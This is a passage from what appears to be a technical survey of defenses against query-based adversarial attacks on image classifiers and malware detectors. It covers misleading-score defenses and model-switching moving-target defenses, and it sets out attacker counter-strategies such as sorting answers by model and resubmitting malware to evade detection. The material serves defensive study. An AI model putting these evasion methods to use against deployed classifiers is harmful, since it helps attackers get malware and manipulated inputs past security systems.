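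On CIFAR-10, most of Square Attack's successes came in its first 100 queries, which is consistent with a search that gets stuck. Those queries reduced accuracy from 94.84% to 81.36%, and the next 2,400 reduced it by less than one more percentage point. The attack succeeds early on images that a few large changes can push across the decision boundary and makes almost no progress on the rest.

Misleading scores work even when the attacker and defender use different losses. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with AAA-linear, accuracy under Square Attack was 82.9% when the attacker used the logit margin, 82.7% with the probability margin, and 82.6% with the cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. Under targeted attacks, AAA kept accuracy at 91.6%, compared with 2.8% without a defense.

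AAA combines well with adversarial training when the attacker may make larger changes. With an ℓ2 limit of 2.5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under Square Attack was 25.2% with adversarial training alone, 63.5% with AAA-linear alone and 73.7% with both.

Misleading scores are less effective against attacks that use substitute models. QueryNet, which trains copies of the target on the target's outputs, reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model defended with AAA-linear to 49.6%, compared with 0.03% without a defense. The defended model kept 80.6% accuracy against Square Attack.

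### Random Logit Scaling

Random Logit Scaling, which multiplies all the logits by one random positive number m, needs no optimization. Dashtbani and colleagues show why this preserves the label. The probability of class i is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit zᵢ, so the ratio of two probabilities after scaling is

p′ᵢ/p′ⱼ = e^(m·zᵢ)/e^(m·zⱼ) = (pᵢ/pⱼ)^m

If class i is more likely than class j, the original ratio is above 1, and any positive power of it is too. In the example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the cat is 2.72 times as likely as the dog. The ratio becomes 1.65 with m = 0.5 and 7.39 with m = 2, but the cat is still more likely than the dog.

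Random multipliers can badly disrupt an attacker's comparison of two images. Let g and g′ be the logit margins of the current and new images, and let m and m′ be their random multipliers. If the service returns logits, the attacker sees margin losses of m·g and m′·g′. If it returns probabilities and two classes share nearly all the probability, the reported loss is tanh(m·g/2) for the current image and tanh(m′·g′/2) for the new one, which preserves the order of the two images. In both cases, the new image appears better only if m′·g′ is smaller than m·g.

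Dashtbani and colleagues draw the scaling factor m uniformly from the range 0.5 to 10. With this range, a new image whose true margin is 10% smaller appears worse in 44% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. Even an image with half the margin appears worse 22% of the time. Random scaling can therefore hide large changes, unlike input noise, which hides only small ones.

A random search that stores its best answer is especially vulnerable. About one multiplier in 19 is below 1, which makes the margin look smaller than it is. If the stored answer had m = 0.6 and the next query gets the average multiplier of 5.25, the new image looks better only if its true margin is less than about 11% of the stored image's true margin.

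Widening the range to 0.5–1,000 reduced Square Attack's success rate against the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 59.85% to 43.05% and Bandit's from 25.73% to 1.56%. It had less effect on NES, whose success rate fell from 79.36% to 73.03%, and hardly any on SignHunter, whose rate fell from 18.83% to 17.85%.

The wider range barely changes the error rate in a single comparison (45% instead of 44% for an image with a 10% smaller margin), so that rate cannot explain the improvement against Square Attack. However, a low draw is now much lower relative to the average, which makes one misleading answer harder to beat. Javeri and colleagues suggest that scaling also helps by turning some answers into near-certainties. About 98% of the draws from the wider range exceed 20. At that multiplier, a logit margin of 1 leaves the runner-up with a probability of at most about two in a billion, so an attacker who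 sees only probabilities learns little more than the label.

How Random Logit Scaling compares with AAA-sine also depends on the range used. Dashtbani and colleagues tested both defenses against Square Attack on four models. With AAA-sine, the attack's success rates were 45.80%, 27.05% and 46.40% on three CIFAR-10 models and 57.20% on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Random Logit Scaling's wider range gave success rates 3 to 9 percentage points lower across the four models, while its narrower range gave higher rates than AAA-sine on all of them. The wider range had a much larger advantage against SignHunter, which succeeded on 15% to 21% of images, compared with 31% to 41% for AAA-sine.

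These success rates may be too low. When Dashtbani and colleagues attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images instead of 1,000, Square Attack succeeded on 69.3% with the narrower range and 53.0% with the wider one. Both rates are about ten points higher than those for 1,000 images, and random sampling would normally explain a difference of only about three points.

Unlike AAA's false scores, those from Random Logit Scaling change from query to query, so an attacker can weaken the defense by averaging the scores from repeated queries.

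### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues return to AAA's fixed intervals but use a curve with many breaks, which they call Dashed Line Defense. It is meant to mislead an attacker who tries to raise the reported loss as well as one who tries to lower it. Let b = ⌊l/τ⌋·τ be the lower end of the interval that contains the true loss l. The defender reports one of two values:

Upper branch: b + h·τ + (1 − h)·(l − b)

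Lower branch: b + h·τ − h·(l − b)

Fu and colleagues use τ = 6 and h = 0.3. In the lowest interval, where b = 0, the upper branch is 1.8 + 0.7·l and the lower branch is 1.8 − 0.3·l. The two lines meet at 1.8 when the true loss l is zero and spread apart as it rises. A better image has a lower reported loss on the upper branch, as it should, but a higher one on the lower branch.

To choose a branch, the defender cuts each interval into 50 strips, each 0.12 wide, and assigns them alternately to the upper and lower branches. The rule is fixed, so the same image always gets the same answer, but the attacker cannot easily tell which branch the answer came from. To report the chosen value, the defender changes only the highest logit. The reported margin stays positive, so the label does not change.

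To see how the trap works, suppose the current image has a true loss of 4.90. This falls on the upper branch, so the reported loss is 5.23. A small improvement to 4.85 stays on the upper branch and lowers the reported loss to 5.20. The next improvement, to 4.75, falls on the lower branch, and the reported loss drops to 0.38. The attacker keeps this image because it looks like a large success.

From then on, every better image with a positive true loss looks worse to the attacker. An image with a true loss of 4.00 falls on the lower branch and gets a reported loss of 0.60, and one with a true loss of 3.70 falls on the upper branch and gets 4.39. The attacker rejects both but accepts a worse image with a true loss of 5.50, because its reported loss is 0.15. As with AAA-linear, the search drifts toward the top of the interval and can escape only with one very large improvement.

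Fu and colleagues prove a limit on how often an attacker can avoid this trap. Their Theorem 4.1 covers a search that accepts a new image only if the reported loss is lower, and it makes three assumptions:

- Each new image lies within a distance r of the current one.
- Moving an image by at most r changes each class score by less than Δ/2, so the true margin loss changes by less than Δ.
- The original image has a true margin loss of at least τ.

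The theorem also replaces the fixed strips with a random choice, in which each answer comes from the upper branch with probability p. Then, even with unlimited queries,

P(success) ≤ p^⌊(τ − Δ)/Δ⌋

The search has to cross the whole lowest interval in steps smaller than Δ. The exponent is the minimum number of images it must accept on the way. Each of them has to get an answer from the upper branch, because one answer from the lower branch ends the search. With p = 0.5 and τ = 6, the attacker's chance of success is at most 0.05% for Δ = 0.5, 3% for Δ = 1 and 25% for Δ = 2. If one step can change the loss by more than 3, the bound is 100%.

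This result limits what the attacker can achieve, and Fu and colleagues found that the theory of input noise lacked such a limit. But its assumptions exclude many practical attacks. NES does not accept or reject individual images, so the theorem does not apply to it. Square Attack begins by changing every pixel by the full ε, which can change the loss greatly in one step. Many images also start with a margin below 6. In the experiments, Square Attack succeeded far more often than the bound for small steps would suggest.

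Fu and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images with standard Square Attack, using ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Model | No defense | Input noise, ν = 0.02 | AAA-sine | AAA-linear | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 53.8% | 61.7% | 79.9% | 76.4% |
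| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 91.9% | 91.0% |

Against this attacker, Dashed Line Defense performs much better than input noise but slightly worse than AAA-linear on all three models. AAA-linear also did better in a second test with an ℓ2 limit. The extra complexity of Dashed Line Defense would therefore be justified only if it does better against attackers who adapt, for example by reversing the search.

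AAA-sine did much worse than AAA-linear, and on two of the models it was no better than input noise. The shape of its curve suggests that this is because AAA-linear pushes the search back toward a true loss of 6, whereas AAA-sine lets it settle near 4.3, where a smaller jump is enough to reach zero. Below a true loss of about 1.7, AAA-sine doesn't reverse the loss at all, so an image that starts with a narrow margin has almost no protection.

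The defense can work even when few answers come from the lower branch. In a test with ε = 0.07, it weakened against standard Square Attack only when the upper branch covered more than 90% of each interval. This fits the logic of the theorem, because even if nine in ten answers come from the upper branch, the chance that ten in a row do is only 35%.

### Gradient Confusion Defense

AAA and Dashed Line Defense both calculate the reported loss from the true loss alone, so a small change to the image that leaves the true loss the same also leaves the reported loss the same. Apart from AAA's confidence correction and the breaks in the curves, the gradient the attacker sees therefore points either in the same direction as the true gradient or in exactly the opposite direction. Javeri and colleagues try to make it point in a different direction from either of these.

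Earlier defenses against model stealing had a similar aim. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) describes one called Prediction Poisoning, which mixes false probabilities with the true ones to turn the gradient used to train the thief's copy as far as possible from the correct direction. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) instead minimized the inner product of the altered and original gradients, using an algorithm that provably finds the best solution. The inner product is found by multiplying the gradients' matching entries and adding up the results, and it is negative when the gradients point in broadly opposite directions.

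Gradient Confusion Defense applies this idea to the gradient with respect to the image. Let f be the true margin loss in probabilities and f̃ the loss the attacker calculates from the returned probabilities. The defender chooses those probabilities to minimize

∇f · ∇f̃

while keeping the sum of the absolute changes to the probabilities (the ℓ1 distortion) within 0.5. Moving 0.25 of probability from one class to another uses up the whole allowance.

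The defender controls only the scores, but the attacker changes pixels. The Jacobian J connects the two by listing how fast each logit rises as each pixel value rises. If the list a contains the slopes of the true loss with respect to the logits, then ∇f = J·a. If b is the corresponding list for the returned probabilities, and the same Jacobian applies, then ∇f̃ = J·b. The inner product becomes

∇f · ∇f̃ = b · (JᵀJ·a)

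Each entry of the matrix JᵀJ corresponds to a pair of classes and measures how much the same pixels affect both logits. Two rival classes may look quite different in the list of scores but depend on almost the same pixels, so replacing one with the other would barely change the gradient's direction. The defender can use the Jacobian to account for this. The ideal b points along −JᵀJ·a, and the defense searches for probabilities whose b is as close to that direction as the distortion limit allows. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, which can take the total change past the limit. If a different class now has the highest probability, the defense swaps its probability with that of the original top class to preserve the label. To save time on ImageNet, Javeri and colleagues change only 20 of the thousand probabilities before rescaling.

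A permitted change to the scores can turn the gradient that the attacker follows. For example, if the true probabilities are 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for fox, the attacker should make the image look more like a dog. The defender moves the dog's entire 0.245 to the fox, for a total change of 0.49. Fox then appears to be the only alternative to cat, so the attacker follows a gradient that makes the image look more like a fox. If each logit depended equally strongly on its own separate set of pixels, this would turn the gradient by about 55°.

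The same algebra shows that the defense cannot fully reverse the list of slopes. As long as the cat keeps the top score, b is positive for the cat and zero or negative for every other class, just like a, so the attacker still learns that lowering the cat's logit helps. The defense can still mislead the attacker about which rival is closest.

The measured angles are consistent with this. For ten ImageNet images under Square Attack, the average angle between the true and exposed gradients ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, with many near 50°. For ten CIFAR-10 images, the average stayed around 25° to 28°, compared with 8° to 10° for AAA-sine.

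Javeri and colleagues relate the angle θ to errors in a random search. Their Theorem 4.4, with every query defended, states that

P(wrong sign) ≥ θ/π − (correction for curvature)

where θ is in radians. The correction grows with the attacker's step and with the number of input values, so for large images the bound is informative only if the step is tiny or the loss is almost linear. Without the correction, an angle of 27° gives errors in 15% of comparisons and 50° gives errors in 28%. A second theorem, on gradient estimation, gives only an upper bound on the attacker's error, the weakness already noted in the theory of input noise.

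These angles seem too small to account for the protection. An attacker who follows a gradient turned by 27° still makes 89% of the progress per step that the true gradient would give, and AAA-sine, with an average angle of only 8° to 10°, also blocked more than half of the attacks in the same study. The explanation may be that the calculation assumes the returned probabilities have the same Jacobian as the original ones, but the defense solves a new optimization problem for each query. The probabilities returned for two similar images can therefore differ in ways the formula does not capture, and a sudden drop could trap a random search just as Dashed Line Defense does. The successful Square Attacks on CIFAR-10 took only 11 queries on average, which again suggests that most attacks either succeed almost at once or get stuck.

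Javeri and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per image. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender. The first four columns of figures are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the last two are for ViT-B/16, a transformer, on ImageNet.

| Attack | ResNet-18: no defense | Random Logit Scaling | AAA-sine | Gradient Confusion | ViT-B/16: AAA-sine | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
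| Bandit, ℓ2 | 82.68% | 4.15% | 3.33% | 0.94% | 8.17% | 3.35% |
| Bandit, ℓ∞ | 98.03% | 25.11% | 38.08% | 28.12% | 22.28% | 21.94% |
| Square Attack, ℓ2 | 87.76% | 12.76% | 9.77% | 4.15% | 10.90% | 12.38% |
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 99.38% | 47.31% | 43.41% | 30.71% | 26.74% | 33.83% |
| SignHunter, ℓ∞ | 98.97% | 21.06% | 32.09% | 14.53% | 15.10% | 21.44% |
| BruSLeAttack | 79.78% | 51.77% | 66.78% | 38.59% | not tested | not tested |

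On CIFAR-10, Gradient Confusion Defense had the lowest success rate in every row except one, where Random Logit Scaling was three points better.

Gradient Confusion Defense's lead only partly carried over to ImageNet. On ViT-B/16, AAA-sine did better against both versions of Square Attack and against SignHunter. The ℓ∞ version of Square Attack succeeded on 26.74% of images with AAA-sine and 33.83% with Gradient Confusion Defense. On a ResNet-50, attacks succeeded slightly less often with Gradient Confusion Defense than with AAA-sine for the ℓ∞ version of Bandit (35.65% versus 37.94%) and for SignHunter (20.17% versus 23.6%). AAA-sine had the best result against the ℓ∞ version of Square Attack, which succeeded on 47.06% of images.

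The comparison also leaves out the strongest competitors against attackers who do not adapt. Javeri and colleagues used the narrower range for Random Logit Scaling, and they excluded AAA-linear because it is vulnerable to attackers who adapt. In tests by Fu and colleagues, accuracy under Square Attack was 18 to 21 percentage points higher with AAA-linear than with AAA-sine. Gradient Confusion Defense beat AAA-sine by a smaller margin, 13 points, against the ℓ∞ version of the attack on CIFAR-10. The models and query budgets differ, so this doesn't show that AAA-linear is better, but AAA-linear, the simplest way to reverse the loss, may still be the most effective defense against an attacker who does not adapt.

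## The case for switching models between queries

Adding noise or returning misleading scores leaves a single model in place, and an attacker can study it for as long as the query budget lasts. A moving-target defense changes which model answers. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, give the example of driver-assistance systems. A manufacturer installs the same model in every car and leaves it unchanged until the next software update, so an attacker who extracts the model from one car has plenty of time to build an adversarial example that works on all of them. Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022), in *Morphence-2.0*, add that once an example fools a fixed model, it will fool that model every time.

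Both papers argue for replacing models from time to time. Other defenders switch models on every query, so that an attacker can't reliably compare two answers, which may come from different models. If a model is replaced only once a month, an attacker can query the same model for that whole month. Switching at random among five models avoids this, but if the same five stay in use for years, an adversarial example that fools one of them remains useful throughout.

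### The offset between two models

Suppose that model j answers the query at x and model i answers the query at x + μu. The attacker then measures the slope

[fᵢ(x + μu) − fⱼ(x)]/μ = [fᵢ(x + μu) − fᵢ(x)]/μ + [fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)]/μ

The first term on the right is a slope of model i. The second comes from an offset between the two models, which is unrelated to the attacker's change to the image. As the attacker's step μ shrinks, the first term approaches a fixed value, but the second keeps growing.

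In the two-pixel example, the margin loss was 0.100 and the slope along u = (1, 1) was 1. Suppose a second model has the same gradient but a margin loss of 0.150. With μ = 0.01, the attacker measures a slope of 6 if the second model answers the second query, and −4 if the models answer in the opposite order. With μ = 0.001, the measured slopes are 51 and −49.

Input noise also causes errors that grow as μ shrinks, but a defender can add only a little of it before labels start to change. Switching between two models preserves the label as long as both give the same top class, even if their margins differ. If one gives the cat a margin of 0.6 and the other 0.9, an ordinary user gets the right label from both.

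The offset is less random than noise, however. If the defender picks each of n models with equal probability, the same model answers both queries in 1/n of comparisons, and there is no offset. In the remaining comparisons, the offset is as likely to be positive as negative. If it is always larger in magnitude than the true change in the loss in those comparisons, the attacker gets the wrong sign in (n − 1)/(2n) of all comparisons, which is 25% for two models and 40% for five.

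### Designs that switch on every query

*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) chooses at random among networks with different architectures each time an input arrives. It sets the probabilities by treating the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender first commits to a probability for each network. The attacker, who can learn these probabilities by watching the system, then picks the most damaging attack from a known list. The game also includes ordinary users, which gives the defender a reason to favor accurate networks when attacks are rare.

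The test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, used a convolutional network (CNN), a simpler multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a hierarchical recurrent network (HRNN). Sengupta and colleagues built one set of adversarial examples on each network with a one-step gradient attack and tested the other networks on it. The first three rows of the table give the accuracies they measured, and the last two are calculated from them.

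| Network that answers | Attack built on the CNN | Attack built on the MLP | Attack built on the HRNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 11.6% | 47.5% | 74.7% |
| MLP | 36.4% | 2.0% | 38.1% |
| HRNN | 35.7% | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Each with equal probability | 27.9% | 24.5% | 40.8% |
| MTDeep: 27.4% CNN, 6.1% MLP, 66.5% HRNN | 29.2% | 29.2% | 29.2% |

The MTDeep probabilities make all three attacks equally effective. The worst-case accuracy is 29.2%, compared with 24.5% when each network is equally likely to be chosen and 11.6% for the best single network. On ImageNet, with six networks and attacks that add one fixed pattern to every image, the worst-case accuracy is 42%, compared with at most 22% for any single network.

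Sengupta and colleagues measure a set of networks' potential for switching by its differential immunity. For each attack, they take the highest and lowest percentage of images on which it fools any of the networks and compute (highest − lowest + 1)/(highest + 1). The differential immunity is the smallest of these values. For the MNIST networks it is 0.29, which comes from the attack built on the CNN. That attack fools the CNN 88.4% of the time and the MLP 63.6%. An attack that fooled only one network would score close to 1, so these networks share most of their weaknesses despite their different designs.

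Switching can also do worse than a single network. When Sengupta and colleagues trained the three networks on adversarial examples and added a stronger attack, the CNN alone mislabeled at most 20% of the altered images, while equal switching mislabeled about 23%. They report 24% for MTDeep, but by their measurements, using the CNN for about 60% of queries and the MLP for 40% would mislabel only 16%, so the 24% is probably the figure for equal switching. They ran the stronger attack on only 20 images, so these differences amount to an image or less.

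In *Block Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) train several copies of a network from different random starting values, cut each in two, and discard the upper parts. The lower parts become parallel channels that share a single new upper part. A short second round of training adapts the upper part to all the channels. For each input, the system picks one channel at random.

With five channels, the success rate of a strong gradient attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 22.2%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 78.7%. With nine channels, the success rate fell to 12.1%, although most of the improvement came from the first four. Wang and colleagues attacked with gradients that changed from one channel to the next, but did not report an attack that averages the gradient over all the channels. Like Sengupta and colleagues, they did not test query attacks.

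A more recent design targets the finite-difference estimate directly. Farshadfar, Sadeghzadeh Mesgar and Jalili (2025), in *Divergent Twins Fencing*, start with an ordinary model f and copy it to make a second model h. They then train h for 20 more rounds to minimize

cross-entropy of h + β · cosine similarity of f(x + δε₁) and h(x + δε₂)

where ε₁ and ε₂ are random directions and δ is a small distance. The cross-entropy keeps h accurate. The other term pushes the outputs of the two models apart near each training image, which makes the offset larger. The service then answers some queries with f and others with h.

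Farshadfar and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 test set with up to 1,000 queries per image. The table gives attack success rates. For the two switching defenses, the clean accuracy is the second model's.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | NES | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.36% | 86% | 84% |
| Two models, ordinary training | 94.30% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Divergent Twins, β = 0.1 | 93.87% | 19.9% | 35.0% |
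| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 93.77% | 18.2% | 39.3% |

Most of the protection comes from simply having a second model. The special training helped considerably against NES but lowered Bandit's success rate by only about four percentage points. The strength of the training hardly mattered, as the success rate of NES stayed between 19.6% and 21.2% across 13 settings of β and δ. This fits the offset formula if ordinary twins already differ by more than the attacker's step changes the loss on most images, because pushing them further apart would then alter few signs. Simple input noise did about as well as the twins, so the evidence that switching improves on noise is weak.

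### Designs that replace models over time

fMTD, a design by Song and colleagues, protects a car whose factory model an attacker may already have stolen. When the car's computer is idle, it copies the factory model several times, randomly changes each copy's parameters, and retrains each one. Retraining these copies is up to four times as fast as training new models from scratch. Each car then has its own secret models, which it can renew later.

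All the copies classify each input, and the majority decides the label. If the copies disagree too much, the system treats the input as an attack and can ask the driver to classify it. Song and colleagues found that adversarial examples built on the factory model still worked on a new model 7% to 17% of the time. The new models also tended to make different mistakes, so a vote can correct the label and disagreement can reveal the attack.

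Every copy takes part in every vote, so successive queries go to the same combined classifier and there is no offset. An attacker who can query the car's system therefore faces a fixed target until the next renewal. The same is true of *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025), which combines the decisions of a pool of networks that detect falsified measurements in an electricity grid and periodically replaces the pool.

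Morphence and its successor Morphence-2.0, both by Amich and colleagues, replace the pool after a set number of queries. They build a pool of n "student" models in three steps:

- They add small random changes to the parameters of an accurate base model, once for each student.
- They retrain each student on its own transformed version of the training images, to restore accuracy and make the students less alike.
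- They train some of the students on adversarial examples.

The student most confident about an input answers the query. Morphence-2.0 first checks whether the input looks unlike the training data, as adversarial examples often do, and sends suspicious inputs to the adversarially trained students. When the pool reaches its query limit, the system replaces it with a new pool it has prepared in the background.

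Amich and colleagues tested the system on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with three gradient attacks and one query attack, and report that it outperformed both the original Morphence and adversarial training of a single model. But the choice of student depends only on the input, so repeating an image before the pool expires gives the same answer. Two nearly identical images will also usually go to the same student, so the difference between their outputs reflects that student's actual slope. Protection against query attacks therefore depends mainly on whether the pool expires before the attack is finished. Square Attack needed an average of only 74 queries against an undefended ImageNet model, so the pool would have to expire after very few queries.

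### How an attacker can sort the answers by model

Defenses that switch at random have the opposite problem, because an attacker can repeat an image and use the different answers to identify the models. The following calculation is theoretical, and none of the papers on these designs tested the attack.

Suppose that the defender picks one of five deterministic models with equal probability. The attacker sends the same image again and again and records each new pattern of scores. The first answer is always new. The next new pattern takes an average of 5/4 queries, and the remaining three take 5/3, 5/2 and 5. The average total is

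1 + 5/4 + 5/3 + 5/2 + 5 ≈ 11.4 queries

After 21 queries, the attacker has a 95% chance of having seen all five patterns. The attacker then sends the image with a small change. If the change affects the scores much less than the models differ from each other, the new scores will be close to one of the five recorded patterns. That pattern identifies the model that answered, and subtracting it from the new scores gives the change in that model's scores, without the offset between models. Every later query near the same image yields a usable slope.

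Small steps make the offset more harmful to an unsuspecting attacker, but they also make the patterns easier to match. If the service returns all the class scores, the attacker can match on ten or a thousand numbers instead of one.

The method becomes slower as the number of models grows, taking an average of 72 queries to identify 20 models and 519 to identify 100. Rarely used models also take longer to appear. Random noise in each answer obscures the patterns if it is as large as the differences between them, and a service that returns only labels hides most of the patterns. The defender can also replace the models before the attacker has used the patterns.

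Another precaution would be to choose the model based on the exact input, so that identical images always go to the same model. The attacker could respond by changing one pixel by one brightness step in each copy, which would hardly affect the scores but would trigger a new choice of model.

Farshadfar and colleagues anticipate repeated queries and suggest adding a little random noise to the outputs, so that no two answers are identical. But they want the noise to be small enough to preserve the differences between the twins, so an attacker can still tell the twins apart.

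A random search may not need to sort the answers by model. Suppose that one of the five models gives the current image the lowest margin loss, and that the attacker has stored this value as the best so far. The search rejects any change scored by one of the other models, because their losses are higher than the stored value. It can progress only when the first model answers, which makes one query in five useful. Square Attack averaged 115 queries on an undefended ResNet-18, and five times that number would still be far below the usual budget. The resulting image would fool at least that one model. Farshadfar and colleagues tested only NES and Bandit, so their results do not show whether Divergent Twins Fencing stops such a search.

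Javeri and colleagues analyze a related kind of switching, in which each query returns the true loss with probability p and a misleading one otherwise. They conclude that the defender should let p approach zero, which means always returning the misleading loss. A simple reason to agree is that with p = 1/2, an attacker who repeats a query would see both values after three tries on average. Their own argument relies on an upper bound that grows as p shrinks if the true and misleading gradients have a negative inner product. That argument is less secure, because the average angles they measured were all below 90°, where the inner product is positive.

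### Moving targets in malware detection

Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, compared four moving-target defenses under the same attacks: MTDeep, Morphence, DeepMTD (a later version of fMTD) and StratDef. StratDef, their own design, chooses randomly among different types of model, using calculated probabilities. For comparison, they also tested an adversarially trained network and two voting systems. Majority voting uses the more common prediction, and veto voting classifies a file as malware if any model does.

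The detectors classify a program from a list of features that are either present or absent, such as the permissions it requests. The attacker changes features of a malicious program until the detector classifies it as harmless, using only changes that should preserve what the program does. All the attackers saw only labels and did not know that the model could change between queries. The black-box attacker had little other information, while the gray-box attacker also had the training data.

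In the query attack, the attacker copied features from harmless programs into the malware one at a time. The black-box attacker chose them at random, and the gray-box attacker began with the most common ones. In the transfer attack, the attacker trained four different kinds of substitute model on the target's outputs, then submitted only examples that fooled at least three of them.

The table gives the average evasion rate followed by the highest on two collections of Android programs (DREBIN and AndroZoo) and one of Windows programs (SLEIPNIR). The averages for the query attacks include the comparison defenses, and the average for the transfer attack also includes weaker attack strategies.

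| Attack | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box transfer | 56% / 96.3% | 12.9% / 42.3% | 50.3% / 96.1% |
| Black-box query | 72% / 99% | 69% / 91% | 90.3% / 100% |
| Gray-box query | 84.6% / 99% | 91% / 94% | 79.6% / 100% |

The black-box query attack needed fewer than 100 queries on average to evade most of the defenses on the Android collections, and fewer than 150 on SLEIPNIR. The Windows programs in SLEIPNIR were harder to disguise because the attacker could add features but not remove them. The transfer rates count only examples that had already fooled the substitute models, so they overstate the share of all malware that would evade the defenses.

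StratDef and veto voting held up best on DREBIN, where the black-box query attack evaded each about 20% of the time. Veto voting also raised many false alarms. In most tests, MTDeep and DeepMTD did no better than the single adversarially trained network.

Rashid and Such also submitted each successful example 100 times. Against every defense except StratDef, the examples worked all 100 times. MTDeep had assigned all the probability to a single network in this setting, so it never switched. DeepMTD renews its models only when the system is idle, and its answers hardly varied either. The poor results for these two defenses are therefore weak evidence of how well random switching works. StratDef did switch, and successful examples from the black-box query attack worked again only about 54% of the time on SLEIPNIR and AndroZoo, but they worked every time on DREBIN.

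Repeated queries can also reveal how a defense works. When Rashid and Such sent each test input 100 times, StratDef's answers varied by an average of 5.7% on DREBIN and 2.7% on SLEIPNIR, which identifies it as a defense that switches models at random. They then sent a single input to Morphence thousands of times. The input's predicted label changed between 3,000 and 5,000 queries and again between 7,000 and 8,000, so they inferred that Morphence's pool of models expired after at most about 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows this can finish an attack before the pool is replaced. Rashid and Such therefore recommend that the timing of replacements not depend only on the number of queries.

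### Whether a random mixture is more robust than its members

The offset makes adversarial examples harder to find, and a mixture of models might also have fewer of them. To study this, researchers assume a stronger attacker, who knows every model and how likely each is to be used, but not which one will process a given query.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, model the problem as a game between a defender, who chooses the classifier, and an attacker. If the classifier is fixed, the attacker moves vulnerable inputs just across its decision boundary. The defender can then do better by moving the boundary, and the attacker can do better in turn by changing the attack, so neither ever reaches a final best choice. Pinot and colleagues prove that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has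 a better worst-case guarantee. The proof assumes that the attacker incurs a small penalty for changing inputs, for example because changes risk detection.

One such mixture combines a model with a second one trained on adversarial examples made for the first. On CIFAR-10, the mixture was 55% accurate under a gradient attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) shows that this attack was too weak. It follows the gradient of the average loss, which can produce an image that fools none of the models. Suppose that model A mislabels a two-pixel image if the first pixel falls by 0.045, and model B mislabels it if the second pixel falls by the same amount. The attacker may change the image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.05. The average gradient points along the diagonal, so the attack lowers each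 pixel by 0.035 and fools neither model. Lowering only the first pixel by 0.05 would fool A, and therefore the mixture half of the time.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, goes through the models one at a time. For each model, it adds the change that would most easily fool that model, scales the total change back to the distance limit, and keeps the result unless it raises the mixture's expected accuracy. A mixture of two ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, built with the method of Pinot and colleagues, had an accuracy of 61.1% under the earlier attack but 40.7% under ARC. The adversarially trained network alone had 45.7%. The mixture also did worse than the single network in all the other combinations of architecture, dataset and distance measure they reported for this method. The two ResNet-20 models were most robust when the first was used for every query.

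If every model in a random mixture is vulnerable on an image, but each to a different change, the attacker's best example fools only one of n equally likely models and works 1/n of the time. If one model withstands every change and the others do not, mixing it with them only adds errors. A mixture therefore beats its best member only when the members are vulnerable on many of the same images but in different ways. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) adds that a random mixture can never be less robust than its worst member, whereas a classifier that averages the members' logits has no such guarantee.

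Even when a mixture is better than its members, a fixed combination of them may do as well. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues examine this question in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2023). Suppose there are only two classes, and let h(x) be the probability that the mixture calls input x malware. Consider the fixed rule "report malware if h(x) exceeds t". If t is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average worst-case error of these rules equals the mixture's worst-case error, so at least one value of t gives a rule that does as well as the mixture or better.

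When all models are equally likely to be chosen, each of these rules reports malware if at least a certain number of models do, as in veto and majority voting. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) also turns a random classifier into a fixed one, by drawing its random choices in advance and taking a majority vote over the resulting classifiers. These results concern an attacker with full knowledge. Random switching can still help against an attacker who can only send queries, by disrupting the attacker's search.

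### Adversarial examples that fool every model

Switching gives no protection against an image that all the models mislabel, so designers try to make the models mislabel different images. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) describes several training methods for this, including some that make the models' gradients perpendicular or opposite to each other. Using different architectures does not by itself ensure that the models make different errors. In the ImageNet test by Sengupta and colleagues, a pattern built to fool the VGG-16 network fooled it on 78.3% of images and fooled its close relative VGG-19 on 73.5%.

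The usual test is to build an attack on one model and try it on another, but a low success rate can be misleading. Dbouk and Shanbhag examined three models from DVERGE, a training method designed to make models vulnerable to different changes. Each model kept an accuracy of about 87% on adversarial examples built for the others. The ARC attack on all three together cut the mixture's accuracy to 14.9%, whereas an attack that fooled just one model at a time would have left it at about 67%. For most images, therefore, some change fooled at least two of the models, although attacks aimed at one model rarely produced such a change.

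The remaining differences between models give less protection when the attacker can retry. An example that fools only one of five equally likely models works on 20% of attempts, which is a real obstacle if it has to work the first time. But an attacker who can resubmit the same file to a malware filter has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

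## How far repeated queries and larger steps undo the randomness

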